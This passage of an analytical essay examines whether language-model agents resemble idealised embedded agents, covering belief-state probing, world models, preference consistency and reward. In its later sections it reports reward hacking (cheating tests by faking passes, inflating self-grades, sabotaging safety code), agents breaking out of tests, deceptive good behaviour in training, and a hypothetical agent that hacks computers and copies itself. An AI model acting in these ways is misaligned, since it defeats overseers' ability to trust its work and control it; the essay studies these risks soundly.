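The most ambitious fix is to give the agent hypotheses that include the agent itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls each hypothesis a "universe". Each universe assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its observations, and the agent updates its beliefs after each action and observation. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, even when other agents in its world are also learning.

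Agents that predict one another have difficulty including the true universe among their hypotheses. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies the other might follow, and each chooses its best response. That response may not be on the other agent's list. Adding it changes the other agent's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may be missing from the first agent's list, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this loop by giving all the agents access to one idealised predictor, whose predictions already account for the agents' use of it. An earlier construction, called a reflective oracle, does something similar by answering at random where a definite answer would contradict itself.

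An agent's choice can be evidence about what others will do, because its beliefs about itself and its world are linked. Suppose two robots each choose whether to cooperate. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. A robot that takes the other's choice as fixed always does better by refusing. But suppose a robot assigns probability $q$ to the other running the same program and therefore making the same choice. If the other runs a different program, the robot expects it to cooperate half the time. The expected utility of cooperating is then $3q + 1.5(1-q)$, and that of refusing is $q + 3(1-q)$. Cooperating is better if $q$ is above 3/7, or about 43%.

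This way of choosing faces the objection from the last section, that an agent should judge an action by what it causes and not by what it is a sign of. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an embedded agent's decision is part of how the universe unfolds, so treating it as an intervention from outside throws away useful evidence. Their reply is persuasive for copies of the same program, but the same reasoning can trap an agent in false beliefs. The agent may take any departure from its usual policy as a sign that it lives in a universe with low rewards, and so never depart from that policy or find out that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any deterministic policy and environment, some initial beliefs make that policy the agent's best response.

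Although the agent is now part of its universe, its history is still an orderly series of actions and observations, so the theory still assumes a fixed channel for both. The agent maximises a reward that arrives with its observations, so it still has an incentive to tamper with them. The agent is not computable, and a practical version would probably lose the guarantee that the true universe is among its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how an agent can safely change its own goals or program.

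### When a false boundary is good enough

A model can be useful even if it draws a false boundary between the agent and the world. Demski and Garrabrant defend studying agents that nobody could run, because these can explain something about agents that people could run. In their view, AIXI is informative about the part of realistic agency that resembles Bayesian updating over a good enough set of hypotheses. But they argue that embedded agents also face problems, such as predicting themselves, that better approximations to AIXI wouldn't solve.

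Treating the agent as separate from its world is most justified when nearly everything that affects the agent comes through its sensors, its task is short, and nothing nearby is copying or predicting it. Designers can help by building this boundary into the system, as they do in many AI products. Short tasks help because small risks of interference add up. If the agent's program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being interfered with at each step, it has a 99% chance of getting through 100 steps untouched, but only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000.

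These figures assume that the risk doesn't depend on what the agent does. The vaccine agent's computer was safe under normal cooling, and a test under those conditions would have found no problem with the boundary. The agent then chose full power, which looked better only because the model left out the damage to its computer. A more capable planner searches more possible actions, so it is more likely to find one that looks good only because the model leaves out such damage.

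## Do real AI systems resemble these agents?

The designer of the planner beside the vaccine fridge gave it a model of its world, probabilities for what it couldn't see, a ranking of outcomes and a method for choosing the best action. Developers don't write these parts into a large language model. They train a network to predict text, adjust it with human feedback and rewards for completing tasks, and connect it to tools. The result might track hidden states without having stable preferences, or have stable preferences but no reliable estimates of its own uncertainty, so evidence for one part is not evidence for the others.

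### Do networks track hidden states?

A simple test uses a hidden Markov model, which is a POMDP without actions. At each step, a hidden state changes at random and produces an observation. A network receives only the observations and has to predict the next one. Researchers know the true probabilities, so they can calculate the exact belief state. They then look for it in the network's internal activity with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to read a quantity from that activity.

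*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) applied this test to transformers trained on a process with three hidden states. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs this process can produce form a fractal. The probe recovered a very similar pattern from the networks, although they were trained only to predict the next observation.

Ordinary language models can do something similar without special training. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave sequences from 75 hidden Markov models to 12 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. As the sequences grew longer, the models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal predictor that knew the true probabilities. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a probe could recover the belief state almost perfectly from nearly every layer.

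But a network may contain information that it never uses. Dai and colleagues changed the network's internal activity so that the probe would read a different belief, then checked whether the prediction changed to match. It did in most layers of Qwen. For a process with a slowly changing state and noisy observations, the change had no effect in the earliest layers, even though the probe could already read the belief there. A smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, predicted poorly. A probe could read its belief state just as well, but changing that state never had the expected effect on the output.

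Dai and colleagues conclude that language models don't carry out exact Bayesian updating. Their behaviour is closer to a formula that weighs the last few observations, even where older ones would help, and that improves as the model sees more of the sequence. This amounts to an approximate belief state that loses older information too quickly.

### Good predictions from a bad map

Two histories that lead to the same belief state should lead to the same behaviour. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A model trained on shortest routes almost always chose a legal turn, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. A probe could also identify the model's current intersection 91% of the time.

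Vafa and colleagues then compared pairs of routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. A model with a correct map should allow the same continuations after both routes. The model scored 0.10 on this test, where the true map scores 1. The map they reconstructed from another of their models had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

The bad map mattered when the model had to take a detour. Vafa and colleagues sometimes forced the shortest-route model to take the legal turn it rated lowest. When they did this at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 6%. A model trained on random walks through the city handled detours much better and scored 0.50 on the comparison of routes. This fits the theorem that broad competence requires a world model, since the shortest-route model was good at only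 one narrow kind of goal.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran a similar test on physics. They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended only on a mass and not on distance.

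In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues trained models on the board game Othello and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructions were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. This suggests that such networks keep enough of the board to predict the next move but not all of it, much as the vaccine agent that remembered only a box's colour could predict its camera image.

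*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure on orbits partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network an unrelated symbol for each bin, so it had to learn which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly, and calculating gravity requires accurate distances. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could see. The table shows how closely the probe's readings match the true quantities, where 1 is a perfect match.

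| Past positions visible | Fit for the force | Fit for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network represented Newton's force when it had a short view, but with a long view it represented Kepler's ellipse and predicted better. An ellipse is enough to work out where a planet will be next month, but not what would happen if the sun's mass doubled. An agent that wants to change the world needs to answer the second kind of question, and training on prediction may not teach it to.

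These networks were small and trained on one kind of data, and Liu and colleagues used a simpler setting than the original, so the results are weak evidence about what today's largest models contain. They are much better evidence that accurate predictions, and even a successful probe, don't establish that a model is coherent.

### Are they unsure when they should be?

An ideal agent also has to know how likely each hidden state is. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) examines models trained to imitate an ideal assistant that learns a user's preferences about flights over five rounds. Probes could recover the ideal assistant's beliefs from the trained models, both before and after the last round of evidence. According to the paper, the probes can't show whether these beliefs affect the recommendations. Finding out would require interventions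 like those of Dai and colleagues.

Most language-model agents have no separate place to store probabilities. They keep a growing log of text and reread it at each step. Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that this makes an agent sensitive to differences that shouldn't matter. In the tiger problem, hearing the tiger on the left, then on the right, then on the left again gives the same belief state as hearing it once on the left, because a sound on the left and a sound on the right cancel out. The logs differ, so a language model might listen again after one and open a door after the other.

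Their remedy is to calculate the belief state in a separate program and show the model the resulting probabilities instead of the log. On the tiger problem and a simulated cyberattack, this gave higher returns, better calibrated beliefs and more consistent decisions than six alternatives. The method requires someone to supply a correct POMDP, which is feasible for the tiger problem but not for most of an assistant's work. Chattopadhayay and Halder also cite evidence that large models are roughly calibrated when they answer factual questions, but that is a different skill from tracking a changing situation over many steps.

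Agents that work over many sessions need to write things down, which creates a further problem. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Belief Memory* that existing memory systems usually store one conclusion as if it were a fact. In their example, an agent's requests to an online service time out several times, and the agent records that the service has failed, although the service may only be limiting how often the agent can use it. The agent then avoids the service, so it never sees the evidence that would correct its mistake.

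Suppose there is a 70% chance that the service is permanently down, a retry lowers utility by 1, and a working service is worth 5. Retrying has an expected utility of 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5, so the agent should try again. But if its memory records only that the service has failed, retrying appears to be worth −1, so the agent gives up. It has acted on the most probable state and ignored the others, which the ideal agent in the vaccine example must not do.

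Liao and colleagues built a memory that keeps several explanations, each with its own score. When new evidence of strength $\Delta$ supports an explanation with score $p$, the score becomes

$$1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),$$

up to a limit of 0.99. For example, evidence of strength 0.4 raises a score of 0.5 to 0.7. Agents with this memory had the best average results on a test of long conversations and a test of simulated household tasks.

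This is still not a belief state. A timeout is evidence for both a permanent failure and a temporary limit, so it can raise both scores, and they needn't add up to 1. The memory also contains only explanations that the agent has already thought of. But it keeps the alternatives, and the improvement suggests that ordinary memory systems lose something useful by discarding them.

### Does a language model have one set of preferences?

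In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether 23 language models have utility functions over states of the world. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, because the order can affect the answer.

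To turn these answers into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and that its utility varies at random around this average with variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability that a model prefers $x$ to $y$ is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

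Larger models fitted this description better. They also had fewer cycles like the earlier one among apples, bananas and cherries. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the rate in the largest models was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models, and report some disturbing ones, including cases where a model valued itself above humans.

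Later work confirms that such choices are predictable. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models in four areas: religions, animals, countries and policies. On pairs left out of the fitting, the utilities predicted the model's choice 94% of the time on average, and at least 89% in every case.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) disputes that a single ranking lies behind the answers. Suppose a model has three rankings and picks one at random each time it answers:

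- a pet, then a holiday, then a bicycle;
- a holiday, then a bicycle, then a pet;
- a bicycle, then a pet, then a holiday.

Suppose an AI system answers each question using one of three rankings, chosen at random with equal probability: pet, holiday, bicycle; holiday, bicycle, pet; or bicycle, pet, holiday. It will prefer the pet to the holiday two times in three, the holiday to the bicycle two times in three, and the bicycle to the pet two times in three. Each ranking is coherent, but no single ranking with random noise would produce this pattern.

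The paper's test compares triples of outcomes. If a model usually prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Language models broke this rule even when the researchers kept the prompt and the order of the options fixed, which rules out some ordinary explanations. But the rule follows from a single ranking only if the noise is equally large for every outcome, and Mazeika and colleagues let it vary. If a model's answers about C are very erratic, it can break the rule and still fit their formula. Cycles in a model's usual choices, as in the holiday example, would be stronger evidence against the formula.

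A model with several rankings of outcomes can still be easy to predict, because the rankings probably agree on most pairs. Their disagreements matter most for close choices, where the model would be inconsistent, unlike an agent that maximised one utility function.

A model's questionnaire answers are also weak evidence of what it will do, since choosing an outcome in a questionnaire doesn't bring it about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* uses its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. The idealised agent can have no such gap, because its utility function is whatever its choices of action maximise.

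Developers try to give their models stable values directly, with mixed success. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If this is right, the preferences a model shows in one setting are a poor guide to its preferences in another.

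Agents that try to maximise a user's utility instead of their own face a related difficulty. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six language models for numerical judgements about a person's preferences regarding flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much the person would pay for something. No single utility function could reproduce the answers, and the inconsistencies were large. An agent that planned with a function fitted to these answers would serve preferences that the language model didn't consistently attribute to the user.

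### Outcomes or the training signal?

Even a system with stable aims might not pursue what its developers rewarded. In one well-known scenario, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicts that a capable model will learn to value reward itself. The people who give feedback make predictable mistakes, so a model that works out what will earn reward scores better than one that honestly tries to help. After training, such a model might seize control to secure more reward, like Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent with the delusion box.

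Alex Turner, another AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training doesn't automatically have this effect. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the change in a network's parameters $\theta$ after it takes action $a$ is proportional to

$$R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $h$ is the history. Reward determines how strongly training reinforces the action. It needn't be an input to the network, and the network needn't represent it at all. A robot rewarded for each good batch of vaccine might come to value good vaccine, or the sight of full boxes, or it might just acquire habits that worked in training.

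*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay sceptical of these risks, adds that reward in this sense exists only during training. To pursue it afterwards, a system would have to extend its idea of reward to something that still exists, such as a number in a particular data centre. The essay compares the system's situation to that of people who lose their religious faith, who don't usually devote themselves to what God would have wanted if he had existed.

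Turner's argument shows that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but training could still produce it. Studies of reward hacking show that systems often learn to get a high score without doing what their developers wanted. Africa and Ting, whose proof about tampering appeared earlier, also tested language models that graded their own work. When the grades determined the reward, the models inflated them without getting more answers right, but they didn't inflate grades that had no effect on the reward.

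That result could mean that the models were trying to get reward, or that training simply reinforced generous grading. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) provides better evidence for distinguishing the two. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that all tests had passed. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging code meant for safety research.

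In another version, the instructions during training told the model that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Similar behaviour had earned similar rewards in both versions, so the difference supports Turner's view that the reward alone doesn't determine what a system comes to value.

Even so, some AI systems may pursue a score. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that agents that had broken out of a test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how it was scored. That looks more like interest in the signal than repetition of an old habit, although an agent might also want to know the scoring rules because they are the best available evidence of what its task is.

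### A boundary that engineers can move

So far, "system" has mostly meant the trained network. A working agent also includes ordinary software, which writes the network's prompts, stores its memories, runs its commands and determines when it stops. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) calls the division between the network and this software the "Cartesian cut". The cut is inside the agent, unlike the Cartesian boundary of the earlier sections, which separates an agent from its environment.

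For example, suppose a language model runs the vaccine store. The network might write "ship batch 12". The surrounding software checks whether the network has permission, sends the order, retries if the order fails, and returns the result as text. The goal is in the prompt, the record of past batches is in a database, and a fixed rule ends the run after 100 steps. If we call only the network the agent, we leave out its memory, the software that carries out its actions, and often the statement of its goal.

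*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* contrasts this design with the brain, where prediction developed to improve control of the body and stays closely linked to movement, memory and the senses. Developers of language models start with prediction and add control later. This lets them reuse the skills recorded in human text, test each tool separately, log every action and restrict what the agent can do. But all the information the network needs must pass through a narrow channel of text, and small changes to the format of a prompt or memory can change the agent's behaviour.

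If a developer edits an agent's stopping rule or memory format, the whole system may act as if it had a different utility function, even though the network hasn't changed. This is a serious objection to treating such an agent as having a single utility function. The formal model can describe the network and the software around it as one policy, but the next software update may replace that policy.

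The objection may weaken with time. Developers increasingly train networks on the results of long sequences of tool use, so the networks learn for themselves when to stop, what to remember and how to recover from errors. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that this trend will continue unless developers resist it. The resulting agents should depend less on the details of their software. They would also rely less on imitating human procedures, which would make them harder to oversee and more likely to exploit gaps in the reward.

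### Will training produce planners?

A utility function on world states is most useful for predicting a system that plans towards the same outcomes in every situation. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* doubts that training will produce such systems, though it accepts that AI systems will have goals in a weaker sense. Suppose a rat has learned to walk three steps and press a lever. If someone moves the lever further away and the rat walks six steps to reach it, we can predict its behaviour better by saying that it is trying to reach the lever than by describing its movements. The essay expects AI systems to be flexible in this way when they carry out a user's request.

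It calls the stronger claim "consequentialist planning". On this view, training gives a system preferences about outcomes beyond its current task. These preferences stay the same in every context, and the system chooses its actions mainly to satisfy them. The essay's main objection is that a system could pursue some outcome in every task without pursuing the same outcome in all of them. For example, an assistant can plan carefully to get one user to a meeting next Thursday and then plan a scientific experiment for another, without any further aim that both plans serve.

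A permanent extra goal would also compete with doing the current task well, so training should tend to weaken it. Defenders of the stronger claim reply that a system with almost any long-term goal would behave well in training if it understood that good behavior helped it survive, so there are many more ways to get such a system than to get an honest one. The essay answers with a parody by the researcher Quintin Pope, in which an image generator could secretly draw a llama and erase it before producing the requested picture. There are countless llamas it could draw, but that is no reason to expect it to draw one.

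The best argument that real AI systems will resemble these agents is that developers want them to do long tasks. Nobody can specify every step of a long task in advance, and small errors add up. Suppose an agent handles each step correctly 99% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the task. Its chance of finishing 500 steps is under 1%. If it can notice and repair 95% of its errors, the chance rises to about 78%. To repair an unfamiliar error, it has to compare the situation with the intended result and find another way to reach it. Training on long tasks therefore favours agents that represent outcomes and plan towards them.

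Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett, whose argument the essay discusses, go further and suggest that training on ambitious tasks will leave a system with some ambitious motivations, because developers can't precisely control which motivations training instils. The essay objects that they don't explain how these motivations would become stable, and that they concede there is little reason to expect complete stability at first. The essay's argument is stronger. Long tasks explain why a system would keep a goal until it finished the task, but the goal could still come from the prompt.

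However, a goal from the prompt may be enough to cause trouble. A reader who replied to the essay imagined a system that becomes a paperclip maximiser only when it happens to read a particular page of text. It then breaks into other computers and gives copies of itself the same page, followed by an update on what it has done so far. The network has no lasting preferences about paperclips, but each new run gets the goal from the page.
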